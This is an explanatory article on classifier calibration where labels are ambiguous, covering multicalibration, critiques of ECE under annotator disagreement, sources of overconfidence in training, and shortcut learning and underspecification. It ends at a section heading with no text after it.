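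A proper scoring rule penalizes the classifier in the example. With two classes, its average Brier score is 0.095, compared with 0.066 for a classifier that makes the same predictions but assigns 99% confidence to the clear inputs and 60% to the ambiguous ones. But the score is a single number for the whole test set, so a developer who saw only 0.095 would not know that most of the avoidable penalty came from 100 ambiguous inputs.

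### Grouping by ambiguity

The direct remedy is to measure calibration separately for clear and ambiguous inputs. In the example, the calibration error is 0.04 for the clear inputs and 0.36 for the ambiguous ones. Lane describes a grouping diagram, a version of the reliability diagram that does something similar without requiring labels for the ambiguous inputs. It divides the inputs in each bin into two groups whose accuracies differ as much as possible, and plots both. It needs each input's features as well as the classifier's output, and researchers seldom use it.

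The groups must not depend on the outcomes used to check calibration. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give the example of a forecast of an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, eight of which turn out to be rainy. The forecast was far too high for the two sunny days, but that is not a fault, because nobody could have picked out those days in advance. Similarly, a classifier will always look overconfident on the inputs it got wrong. A developer who uses annotators' votes to decide which inputs are ambiguous should therefore use separate votes as the labels. Otherwise, the same unusual vote could put an input in the ambiguous group and also count as an error there.

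Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who were concerned with fairness, formalized calibration within groups as a requirement called multicalibration. Suppose a bank predicts whether people in a poor community will repay a loan. Of 1,000 residents, 200 have a 90% chance of repaying and 800 have a 20% chance, so the average is 34%. A bank that assigns 34% to everyone is perfectly calibrated for the community, but its prediction is 56 points too low for the residents most likely to repay.

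Multicalibration requires the predictions to be calibrated within every group in a collection $\mathcal{C}$, and the groups may overlap:

$$\bigl|\,v - \mathbb{E}_{i \in S_v}[\,p_i^*\,]\,\bigr| \leq \alpha \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ in } \mathcal{C} \text{ and every stated probability } v$$

Here $S_v$ contains the members of group $S$ who receive the prediction $v$, $p_i^*$ is the true probability for person $i$, and $\alpha$ is the largest error allowed. The full definition allows exceptions for a small part of each group. The collection can't include every group, because that would require a perfect prediction for each person. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit it to groups that a simple rule can identify from the data, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

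Their algorithm starts with any set of predictions and searches for a group and a stated probability where the predictions are off by more than $\alpha$ on average. It shifts those predictions by the size of the error and repeats the search until it finds no more such errors. The final predictions are at least as accurate as the original ones, measured by squared error. If $\mathcal{C}$ included the ambiguous inputs and the clear inputs from the worked example as separate groups, the algorithm would lower the confidence on the ambiguous inputs from 96% to about 60% and raise it on the clear inputs from 95% to about 99%.

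Multicalibration helps with ambiguous inputs only if the algorithm can recognize them. Blur in a photograph is easy to measure, but a sentence with two readings may look like any other sentence. The algorithm also needs enough labelled members of each group. In the simplest analysis, the number of examples required grows only slowly with the number of groups but steeply as the smallest group shrinks. The algorithm cannot correct its confidence on a group with no labelled members, so multicalibration can address label ambiguity but would not help with the lion from the earlier example.

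Developers have been slow to adopt the method. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by researchers at Meta, attributes this to the need to specify groups by hand, the difficulty of running existing algorithms on large data sets and the risk of worsening other measures of performance. Its algorithm does not require a list of groups, but practical experiments usually still check a fixed set of groups defined by attributes or other information in the data set, according to *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026).

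In many cases, a separate multicalibration step may be unnecessary. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* reports tests on tables, images and text of models ranging from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) reports that, on some tasks, ordinary calibration methods gave better results within groups than setting aside data for a separate multicalibration step.

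These results are reassuring about groups such as those defined by race or income, but they are weaker evidence about ambiguous inputs, which are inherently harder to classify accurately. One level of confidence could suit two income groups, since they might be equally easy to classify, but it can't suit both photographs that people label the same way 99% of the time and photographs that they label the same way 60% of the time.

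### The case against ECE where people disagree

The worked example counts each answer as right or wrong. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that this makes ECE meaningless for inputs on which informed people differ. Data sets usually keep only the label that most annotators chose, so ECE measures how often a classifier agrees with the majority rather than the probability that a person would choose the label.

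If 60% of people call each of 100 blurred photographs a cat and 40% call it a dog, a classifier that gives exactly these probabilities matches human judgment perfectly. But the majority label is "cat" every time, so the classifier has an accuracy of 100%, a confidence of 60% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.4. It could reach an ECE of zero only by giving "cat" a probability of 100% for every photograph. In general, a classifier that always outputs the annotators' vote shares has an ECE of one minus its average confidence. Baan and colleagues consider a measure unsuitable if it penalizes such a classifier.

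They tested the argument on ChaosNLI, a data set of sentence pairs. For each pair, annotators decide whether the first sentence makes the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. ChaosNLI contains pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, with 100 new votes for each. In one pair, the first sentence describes an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom and the second says that she is sewing. The votes split 35, 31 and 34.

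Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a classifier's probabilities $f(x)$ with the annotators' vote shares $\bar{\pi}(x)$. The first two apply to a single input $x$:

$$\text{EntCE}(x) = H(f(x)) - H(\bar{\pi}(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \bigl|f_c(x) - \bar{\pi}_c(x)\bigr|$$

EntCE compares how undecided the classifier and the annotators are, as measured by entropy $H$. A negative value means the classifier is more certain than the annotators. DistCE is the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to make the classifier's distribution match the annotators'. RankCS is the share of inputs for which the classifier ranks all the classes in the same order as the annotators.

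If a classifier gives one of the blurred photographs a 99% chance of showing a cat, its DistCE is 0.39 and its EntCE is −0.62. It still ranks the classes correctly, with "cat" ahead of "dog". A prediction can therefore do well on one of the three measures and badly on another, and DistCE is the strictest.

For the case study, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on a standard collection of sentence pairs. They also tested a version with temperature scaling, which softened its probabilities. They chose the amount of softening that gave the lowest ECE on the test data itself, so the figures show the method at its best.

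| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Annotators' vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the voted label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The vote shares have the worst ECE of the three, and the softened model's ECE is almost perfect. But softening barely brought the model closer to human judgment, as measured by DistCE. It led to fewer very large errors, but also to fewer inputs on which the model matched people almost exactly. On average, the model was more certain than the annotators before softening and less certain afterward.

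Baan and colleagues estimated how low DistCE could realistically be by drawing 20 of the 100 votes for each pair and treating the vote shares as a classifier's prediction. They did this twice, and the two sets of errors had almost the same distribution, with a divergence of 0.004. The divergence between the first set and RoBERTa's errors was 0.688, and softening RoBERTa's predictions reduced it only to 0.611.

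The alternative measures need many votes for each input. With only one vote, DistCE equals one minus the probability the classifier gave that label. For the blurred photograph, a classifier that states 60% and 40% would then have an average DistCE of 0.48, while one that is certain of "cat" would have 0.40. With too few votes, DistCE therefore gives better scores for the overconfidence it is meant to detect. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that few data sets have enough annotations. They add that careless votes can look like real disagreement, and that one set of vote shares may combine groups of people who judge differently.

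### Drawing labels from the annotators

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, calculate ECE using a label drawn at random from each input's annotator distribution instead of the voted label, and average the result over 100 such draws. A confidence of 60% is then correct if a randomly chosen annotator would agree with the classifier 60% of the time. They argue that this reflects what users experience when they compare the classifier's answer with one person's judgment.

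The central objection of Baan and colleagues applies to majority-vote labels, and ECE is well defined once the labels reflect the disagreement. A classifier that reports the vote shares for the 100 blurred photographs now has a confidence of 60% and an accuracy of about 60%, so its ECE is close to zero. A classifier that reports 100% confidence has an ECE of about 0.4.

But the new labels do not stop errors from canceling. Suppose that 99% of annotators agree on each clear input in the worked example, that 60% agree on each ambiguous one, and that the classifier always picks the majority label. Measured against voted labels, it is always right, its ECE is 0.049, and it appears underconfident by 4 points on the ambiguous inputs. With randomly drawn labels, its accuracy returns to about 99% on the clear inputs and 60% on the ambiguous ones, so examining the groups separately reveals the overconfidence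 of 36 points. But the overall ECE falls to about 0.005, which makes the classifier look almost perfectly calibrated, and even that small remainder comes from chance variation between draws.

DistCE avoids this problem because it takes the size of each error before averaging. With two classes, it is 0.04 for each clear input and 0.36 for each ambiguous one, for an average of 0.072. In their theoretical work, Tao and colleagues use a similar quantity, the gap on each input between the classifier's confidence and the share of annotators who would choose its answer. They report the Brier score and log loss alongside ECE. When a data set has many votes for each input, there is little reason to rely on ECE alone.

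Many data sets have only one label for each input, and sometimes no others could exist. A patient either recovers or does not, and nobody can repeat the same illness 100 times to measure the probability of recovery. The objection to voted labels does not apply here, because each outcome is already a single draw from the possible ones, but DistCE cannot be calculated. The only way to discover that a classifier is overconfident about such patients is to group them by something known beforehand, such as an inconclusive test result, and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions.

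## Why does training produce wrong confidence where labels are ambiguous?

Most classifiers learn by minimizing log loss, usually called cross-entropy in machine learning. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, so training should lead a classifier to output the true probabilities, such as a 0.6 probability of "cat" for a blurred photograph that 60% of people call a cat. Training often fails to do this, partly because few data sets record how people disagreed and partly because a large network can memorize its training labels.

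### What log loss favors

Suppose that many people label the photograph and that training treats each label as a separate example. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of $s$ and "dog" the rest, its expected loss is

$$L(s) = -0.6 \ln s - 0.4 \ln(1-s).$$

The slope of the expected loss is $-0.6/s + 0.4/(1-s)$, which is zero when $s = 0.6$. The expected loss is then 0.67. At a confidence of 0.97 it rises to 1.42, because 40% of the labels are "dog" and each of them adds a loss of 3.5.

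Individual training steps lead to the same point. For an example with label $y$, the loss is $-\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_j$ is the score for class $j$. Its derivative with respect to the score for class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Training moves each score in the opposite direction, in proportion to the label minus the probability. At a probability of 0.6, a "cat" label raises the cat score by 0.4 units and a "dog" label lowers it by 0.6. Over ten labels, six increases of 0.4 and four decreases of 0.6 cancel. At 0.97, the six increases shrink to 0.03 and the four decreases grow to 0.97, so the confidence quickly falls.

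### Labels chosen by vote

If the data set keeps only the voted label, every example of the photograph is labeled "cat". The expected loss is then $-\ln s$, where $s$ is the model's confidence in "cat". This loss is 0.51 at the correct probability of 0.6 and 0.03 at 0.97, so the correct probability has about 17 times the loss of the overconfident one. The loss keeps falling as $s$ approaches 1, because each "cat" label raises the cat score in proportion to $1 - s$ and no "dog" label lowers it. Log loss is still a proper scoring rule, but it now favors the probabilities of the voted labels, which give "cat" a probability of 1.

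This distorts confidence more when there are more voters. For photographs that 60% of people call a cat, a panel of three chooses "cat" about 65% of the time, a panel of five about 68% and a panel of 101 about 98%. A network that cannot tell such photographs apart would therefore learn a confidence of about 0.65 from panels of three, which is only slightly too high, but close to 1 from large panels.

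Tao and colleagues demonstrate the effect with artificial data in three clusters. Points in the middle cluster have a 70% probability of belonging to one class and a 30% probability of belonging to another, while labels in the other two clusters are certain. The voted label in the middle cluster is always the more common class. The researchers trained a small network on the voted labels and then applied temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, also chosen using voted labels. That number was 0.62, which makes every score about 1.6 times as large. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.033 to 0.011 against voted labels but rose from 0.063 to 0.096 against labels drawn from the true probabilities. The remaining error was concentrated in the middle cluster.

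### One label per input

Overconfidence can also arise without voting. Suppose a training set contains 100 different blurred photographs, and 60% of people would call each one a cat. If one person labels each photograph, about 60 will be labeled "cat" and 40 "dog". A classifier that gives every photograph a 0.6 chance of being a cat has an average loss of 0.67. A network with enough parameters can reduce this loss almost to zero by using incidental details, such as a patch of background, to tell the photographs apart and reproduce each label. Because each photograph has only one label, no conflicting label raises the loss as the network becomes more certain.

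These details are useless for labeling a new photograph. If the network copies the label of the most similar training photograph, it will answer "cat" 60% of the time and agree with a new annotator in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. Always answering "cat" would agree with the annotator in 60% of cases.

Confidence continues to rise after the network has fitted every label. The gradient $p_k - y_k$ shrinks as the probability approaches the label but never reaches zero, so further training keeps widening the gap between the two scores:

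| Gap between scores | Confidence | Loss on a training photograph | Expected loss on a new photograph | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 1.16 | 52% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.010 | 2.22 | 52% |
| 9.2 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | 4.42 | 52% |

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that prolonged training makes logistic regression overconfident when labels are noisy and the model has more parameters than training examples. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of an input's features into a probability for one of two classes. As training continues, the proportions between the weights settle, and because these determine which class the classifier picks, its answers stop changing. But the weights keep growing without limit, and their size determines the classifier's confidence,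 which therefore approaches 100%.

Wu and colleagues measure calibration by the average squared difference between the stated and true probabilities for each input, so errors on different inputs cannot cancel. With unlimited training, this error never falls below a positive constant. If training stops at the right time, the error approaches zero as the number of examples grows. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which a developer does not know, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it. Stopping early has a similar effect to penalizing large weights.

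In *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) prove that training a shallow neural network with early stopping can bring its predicted probabilities as close as desired to the true ones. They do not show that early stopping is necessary.

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, observed the same progression in a Vision Transformer. They trained it to distinguish cars from trucks using 10,000 synthetic images, passing through the full set 100 times. For about the first 600 batches, the network's error rate and ECE on new images fell together. After that, the error rate kept falling while the ECE rose, and by batch 992 most predictions had a confidence of at least 90%. By batch 4,032, the network made almost no errors on the training images, and its ECE on new images was close to its error rate on those images. Memorization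 leads to this result because a classifier that is always certain is overconfident by exactly the share of answers it gets wrong.

The network's expected calibration error (ECE) on the training images approached zero, so checking calibration on those images would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers used new images in every pass, the ECE on test images also stayed low, at about 0.05 or less, because memorizing an image does not reduce later losses if the image never appears again.

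Carrell and colleagues found a similar pattern in convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers. A network's ECE differed between new and training images by no more than its error rate did. They say this holds in many ordinary settings, but they don't claim it is a law. It may help explain why a network's size doesn't reliably predict its calibration. A large network can be well calibrated if it performs about as well on new data as on its training data.

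### Overconfidence with plenty of data

Lane describes memorization as the usual explanation of overconfidence but notes that it is not the only one. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, prove that logistic regression is overconfident even when it has far more examples than parameters and the true probabilities follow its own formula. With $d$ features and $n$ examples, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by approximately

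$$C_p \cdot \frac{d}{n}$$

at every confidence level $p$ above 50%, where $C_p$ is a positive number that depends on the level. The result applies when both $d$ and $n$ are large and their ratio is small.

Confidence comes out too high because the learned weights partly fit accidents in the sample. Some inputs get a high score only because of these accidents, so the true scores of high-scoring inputs are closer to zero on average. Suppose the true scores average 80% of the learned ones. A stated probability of 90% corresponds to a log-odds score of 2.2, and 80% of that score gives a probability of 85%. Variation in the true scores lowers this figure a little further, because the curve that converts scores to probabilities flattens toward the top. A score above the average therefore raises the average probability less than a score equally far below lowers it.

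In simulations by Bai and colleagues with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, logistic regression was always overconfident, though less so as the data grew. It was also overconfident when they trained it on 25,000 photographs from five classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color images. They then drew new labels at random from the fitted model's own probabilities, so that the model's formula was correct for those labels, and trained again. The overconfidence got worse, so a wrong choice of model was not the cause.

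Underconfidence is possible in this theory but hard to get. Bai and colleagues had to replace the usual curve with one designed to produce underconfidence, which even then appeared in simulation only at confidence levels between 50% and 51%.

The effect is modest when data are plentiful, since ten times as many examples reduce it to about a tenth. It matters most for simple classifiers with limited data, such as a medical risk score fitted to a few hundred patients. Large networks that can fit every label can also memorize the labels, which has a much stronger effect.

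### Data sets that leave out disputed inputs

A classifier's training data may also contain little disagreement because the data set's makers removed the inputs that people would dispute. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, points out that the students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told "It's worse to include one that shouldn't be included than to exclude one". ImageNet's makers accepted an image only if several online workers agreed on its label.

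Aitchison models this selection with a simple rule: an image enters the data set only if all $S$ labellers choose the same class. If a single labeller would choose class $k$ with probability $p_k$, the share of accepted images with that label is

$$\frac{p_k^S}{\sum_j p_j^S}.$$

If 60% of people would label a blurred photograph "cat", a rule that keeps only photographs on which all three labellers agree will keep 28% of such photographs. It will keep 97% of photographs on which 99% of people agree. The rule also distorts the labels of the blurred photographs it keeps, so that 77% are "cat" instead of 60%. With seven labellers, it keeps only 3% of the blurred photographs, and 94% of those are labelled "cat". Requiring $S$ labellers to agree has the same effect as multiplying a classifier's scores by $S$. Even a classifier that learned the accepted labels perfectly would therefore be overconfident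 on unfiltered photographs. A test set selected by the same rule would not reveal this overconfidence.

People disagree little about how to label CIFAR-10 images. When about 50 people later labelled each of the 10,000 test images, they all agreed on almost half of them. On more than three-quarters of the images, at most two people disagreed with the rest.

Aitchison's experiments address a puzzle about Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many possible sets of parameters and give more weight to those that fit the data better. Researchers had found that these networks perform better if they exaggerate this weighting, as if each label counted several times. Under the unanimity rule, each label represents several people who agreed, so Aitchison predicted that the exaggeration would help more on data selected by that rule.

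Galaxy Zoo 2 is a collection of galaxy images, each classified by about 50 volunteers. Exaggerating the weighting changed the error rate by a factor of about three on the galaxies with the strongest agreement, but by only about 20% on a random selection. On CIFAR-10 images, the benefit of exaggerating the weighting almost disappeared when the network received all 50 labels for each image instead of one. Adding random errors to the labels removed the benefit and eventually reversed it.

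These results suggest that selection leaves a detectable pattern in the labels, but they don't measure how overconfident an ordinary classifier becomes on disputed inputs. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) argues that requiring unanimity is the most extreme form of selection. Real data sets often include examples with some disagreement, so the effect should be weaker than in Aitchison's model.

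Selection also limits what a classifier can learn. If almost no blurred photographs remain, the training data contain little evidence about how confident the classifier should be about them, so its response depends on how it extends patterns from clear images.

### The curse of ambiguity

A network can also fail to learn the probabilities accurately. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) argue in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that the more outcomes can follow a text, the harder it is for a network to learn their probabilities. They use "ambiguity" to mean any spread of probability over several outcomes, so "the cat sat on the" is ambiguous because "mat", "floor" and "couch" could all come next, even though its meaning is clear.

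In their theory, each context has $k$ equally likely next tokens (words or word fragments), and every other token has zero probability. When probabilities are unequal, they use the exponential of the entropy as the effective number of outcomes, which is 1.96 for the photograph with a 60% to 40% split. A language model converts a context into a list of $h$ numbers, called an embedding. A final layer computes a score for each of the $d$ tokens in the vocabulary as a weighted sum of those numbers. Most of the analysis concerns this final layer.

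**Storage.** The number of contexts whose probabilities the layer can store is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{hd}{k}.$$

All the contexts share the same $hd$ weights, so recalling one also picks up interference from the others. A context with $k$ outcomes affects the scores of $k$ tokens. For $n$ contexts, the variance of the interference is about $nk/(hd)$, and recall fails once the interference is as large as the difference between the scores of right and wrong tokens. Zucchet and colleagues also prove an upper limit that matches this scaling up to logarithmic factors. In their experiments, a trained layer with $h = d = 128$ could store 1,028 contexts with four outcomes each, but only 385 with 16. An exact inverse relationship would have given 257, so capacity fell somewhat more slowly than in the theory.

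**Embedding size.** To represent every possible set of $k$ equally likely tokens, the embedding needs at least $2k$ numbers. One way to see why $2k$ is enough is to give each token a position $t$ on a line and treat the embedding as the coefficients of a polynomial, whose height at $t$ is the token's score. The $k$ correct tokens must tie for the highest score, which requires a polynomial with $k$ equally high peaks, such as

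$$-(t-t_1)^2 (t-t_2)^2 \cdots (t-t_k)^2.$$

This polynomial has degree $2k$ and therefore $2k$ coefficients, apart from a constant that does not affect the softmax. Multiplying all the scores by a large number then moves almost all the probability to the correct tokens. Zucchet and colleagues prove that embeddings with fewer than $2k$ numbers cannot work in general, and their construction for slightly inaccurate embeddings needs more than $2k$. The limit is high for large models. OLMo-2 13B, an open language model with 13 billion parameters, has embeddings of 5,120 numbers, enough in principle for 2,560 equally likely tokens.

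**Speed.** Zucchet and colleagues measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra log loss that results from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. If all scores start out equal and $k$ is much smaller than $d$, the divergence after training time $t$ is approximately

$$\ln\frac{d}{k} - \frac{t}{k} \;\text{ early in training,} \qquad \frac{k}{t} \;\text{ late in training.}$$

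With ten possible outcomes, the divergence at first falls a tenth as fast as with one, and late in training it is about ten times as large.

**Sampling noise.** Each training step uses only one of the $k$ possible tokens, raising its score and lowering the others. The scores of the correct tokens therefore keep fluctuating instead of settling at the same value. With a learning rate of $\eta$, which sets the size of each step, the fluctuation leaves an average divergence of

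$$\eta\,\frac{k-1}{4k}.$$

This noise floor is zero for a single outcome, $\eta/8$ for two, and approaches $\eta/4$ as the number of outcomes $k$ grows, so reducing the learning rate $\eta$ lowers it. The paper's main text sets the learning rate to 1 and gives the floor as $(k-1)/4k$. Since the derivation assumes small steps, the dependence on $k$ is more informative than the absolute value.

Part of the difficulty is the number of samples needed, which is not specific to neural networks. Even someone who just counted outcomes would need about 29 draws, on average, to see each of ten equally likely outcomes at least once.

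To test the theory on complete models, Zucchet and colleagues counted which words follow each pair of words in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They generated new text from these counts, so they knew the true next-word probabilities for every pair. They then trained a four-layer transformer with four million parameters on about 98 million words of this text. Among equally common pairs, the model's predictions diverged more from the true probabilities as the effective number of next words increased.

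Adding parameters or training for longer reduced the error about equally for all pairs. Using larger embeddings or training on the true probabilities instead of sampled words helped mainly where many words could follow. Training on the true probabilities is related to training on records of human disagreement.

The model was underconfident. It consistently gave too much probability to words that never followed the pair, so its predictions were more spread out than the true probabilities. If "mat" and "floor" each have a true probability of 50%, such a model might give them 40% each and divide the remaining 20% among wrong words. Its confidence in "mat" would be too low, yet a fifth of the words sampled from it would be wrong.

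The training conditions explain the difference from the memorized photographs. A common pair of words appeared many times with different continuations, so the model could not reduce its loss by memorizing just one continuation. It also began with its probability spread across a vocabulary of 2,000 words, and training gradually removed probability from the wrong words. With too little capacity or training, some probability remains on them.

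The evidence from full-sized language models is less direct, because nobody knows the true probabilities of natural text. Zucchet and colleagues used the predictions of OLMo-2 13B as a substitute and measured the KL divergence between them and the predictions of a one-billion-parameter version. They estimated how common each context was by counting other contexts with similar embeddings. Among contexts of similar frequency, the two models differed more where more tokens could follow, with a correlation of up to about 0.61. This result alone does not show whether the smaller model was too confident or too cautious, because KL divergence measures only the size of the difference.

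Natural text also contains patterns that the theory leaves out. The two models agreed closely on some rare contexts. In 61% of these cases, the preceding token had appeared earlier in the passage with the same continuation, so a model could copy that continuation. Structure in language, such as synonyms, probably also makes some rare contexts easier to learn.

### When to expect each error

The direction of the error depends mainly on which labels a network receives and how closely it fits them:

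| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Expected confidence on ambiguous inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Votes of large panels | Close | Near 100%, so too high |
| One sampled label per input, used repeatedly | Almost perfect | Near 100%, sometimes for the less likely class |
| Sampled labels on new examples throughout training | About as close as on new data | Near the true probabilities |
| Sampled labels with many possible outcomes | Incomplete | Too low, with probability on wrong outcomes |
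| Only labels on which people agreed | Close | Too high, depending on how strict the selection was |

An image classifier is more likely to be overconfident than a language model in its initial training. An ambiguous photograph usually has only two or three plausible labels, so the limits on storage and embedding size hardly matter, and developers often train on the same images many times, which helps the classifier memorize them. A language model in its initial training instead has many plausible next tokens and a vast amount of text. Later training on a small set of answers could make the same model overconfident if it processes them repeatedly, because it could memorize them too.

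Developers can check for memorization by comparing error rates on training data and new data. A large gap suggests overconfidence, but a small gap does not rule it out when the labels in both sets were chosen by vote. A network could then predict the vote equally well on both sets and still be far too confident about how any one person would label an input.

Label smoothing, a common training technique, can make the same classifier underconfident on clear inputs and overconfident on ambiguous ones. It takes part of each label's weight and divides it equally among all the classes. If that part is 10% and there are ten classes, the target for the labelled class is 91% on every input. A network that learned this target from majority-vote labels would be underconfident by 8 points on photographs that 99% of people label the same way, and overconfident by 31 points on photographs where people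 split 60% to 40%.

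## Why does a classifier not notice that its training data leave the answer open?

A classifier trained on house cats and dogs might confidently call a lion a dog even if every label in its training data is correct. Several rules fit those data equally well, but training produces only one of them, and the softmax confidence depends only on that one.

### How training settles on one rule

Suppose that a simple classifier receives two measurements of each animal, $x_1$ for its pupils and $x_2$ for the shape of its face. Both are +1 for every house cat and −1 for every dog. The classifier combines them into a score $z$, the gap between its cat and dog scores, and the softmax function turns the gap into a probability:

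$$z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, \qquad p(\text{cat}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A lion has round pupils and a cat's face, so its measurements are −1 and +1.

| Weight on pupils | Weight on face | Confidence on each training image | Answer for the lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | Dog, 98% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | Cat, 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% each |

All three classifiers have the same loss on every training image, and adding a million more images of house cats and dogs would not change that. Confidence measures how far an input lies from the boundary where $z = 0$. The pupil rule puts the lion as far from that boundary as it puts any dog. The formula does not include the number of training examples that fit the pupil rule better than the face rule, which here is zero.

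Training still has to produce one particular pair of weights. If both weights start at zero, each example changes them in proportion to the measurements, so they stay equal and the lion gets 50%. This apparent caution depends on the units of measurement. If the pupil measurement is +3 or −3 instead, its weight grows three times as fast. By the time the classifier is 98% confident on the training images, the weights are 1.2 and 0.4. The lion's score is then −3.6 + 0.4 = −3.2, which means "dog" with 96% confidence.

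### Shortcuts and simplicity bias

Taylor and colleagues expected classifiers to find very simple boundaries, such as one based on the brightness of a tank photograph. Later controlled experiments confirmed this. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a "shortcut" if it works on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all gave the right answer. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

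A convolutional network could not have learned that shortcut, because its filters respond to a pattern wherever it appears. It can still learn other shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that performed well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly poorly on those from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

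In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), each training image was a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy. Randomly swapping the vehicles in the test images barely changed the networks' scores, but randomly swapping the digits left them no better than chance.

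The networks had learned nothing usable about the vehicles, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. No training image paired a one with a car, so a reliable classifier would have low confidence on an image that did, but these networks' confidence did not drop. Shah and colleagues point out that a monitor using a network's scores to detect unfamiliar inputs would also miss such images.

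They call the preference for the easiest rule simplicity bias. In further tests with artificial data, they defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. Networks relied on a single simple feature even when 249 more complex ones were equally informative. When the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy and the complex ones allowed 100%, the networks still stopped at about 95%. Changing the optimizer, penalizing large weights and randomly switching off units during training made no difference.

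*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) offers an explanation. Simple features grow faster during training, and once they classify the training set perfectly, further training does little to develop the others. The other features remain in the network, but so weakly that a later layer would need weights about 50 times the normal size to use them.

Photographs don't come with a measure of simplicity, so nobody knows how often the effect is this extreme outside the laboratory. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence from more natural images. Models trained on two collections of photographs depended on only a small number of combinations of their inputs.

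### Identical training, different rules

When one rule is clearly easiest to learn, simplicity bias pushes every training run toward it. Otherwise, chance can determine which rule a run learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

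One of their examples is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at first and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, $\beta - 1/D$. A rate of 0.2 fits both $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$. The two curves are indistinguishable at the start, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first and about 30% at the peak of the second.

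For the main experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that sets random parts of training such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs was almost identical, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones.

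They also counted how often two copies gave different answers. The second test set in the table, ObjectNet, shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. BiT is a larger model first trained on 300 million other images, and the researchers made 30 copies of it.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Pairs disagree on ImageNet | Accuracy on ObjectNet | Pairs disagree on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
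| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 16.0% | 25.9% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 86.2% | 6.4% | 52.0% | 25.3% |

The models disagree on ObjectNet partly because it is difficult, and two models that are usually wrong can be wrong in many different ways. More training data reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it.

Confidence also varied. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two copies that they compared in detail had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data, but markedly different calibration on a fifth. A clinic that tested both copies only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

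D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, where several rules fit the training data equally well, from cases where the best rule for the training data is wrong. In one set of skin photographs, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious moles, and a classifier learned to rely on the ink. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, so any model that fit those data well would use them. Retraining with another seed reveals underspecification but would not reveal this problem, because the retrained model would also rely on the ink.

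### Near certainty far from the data

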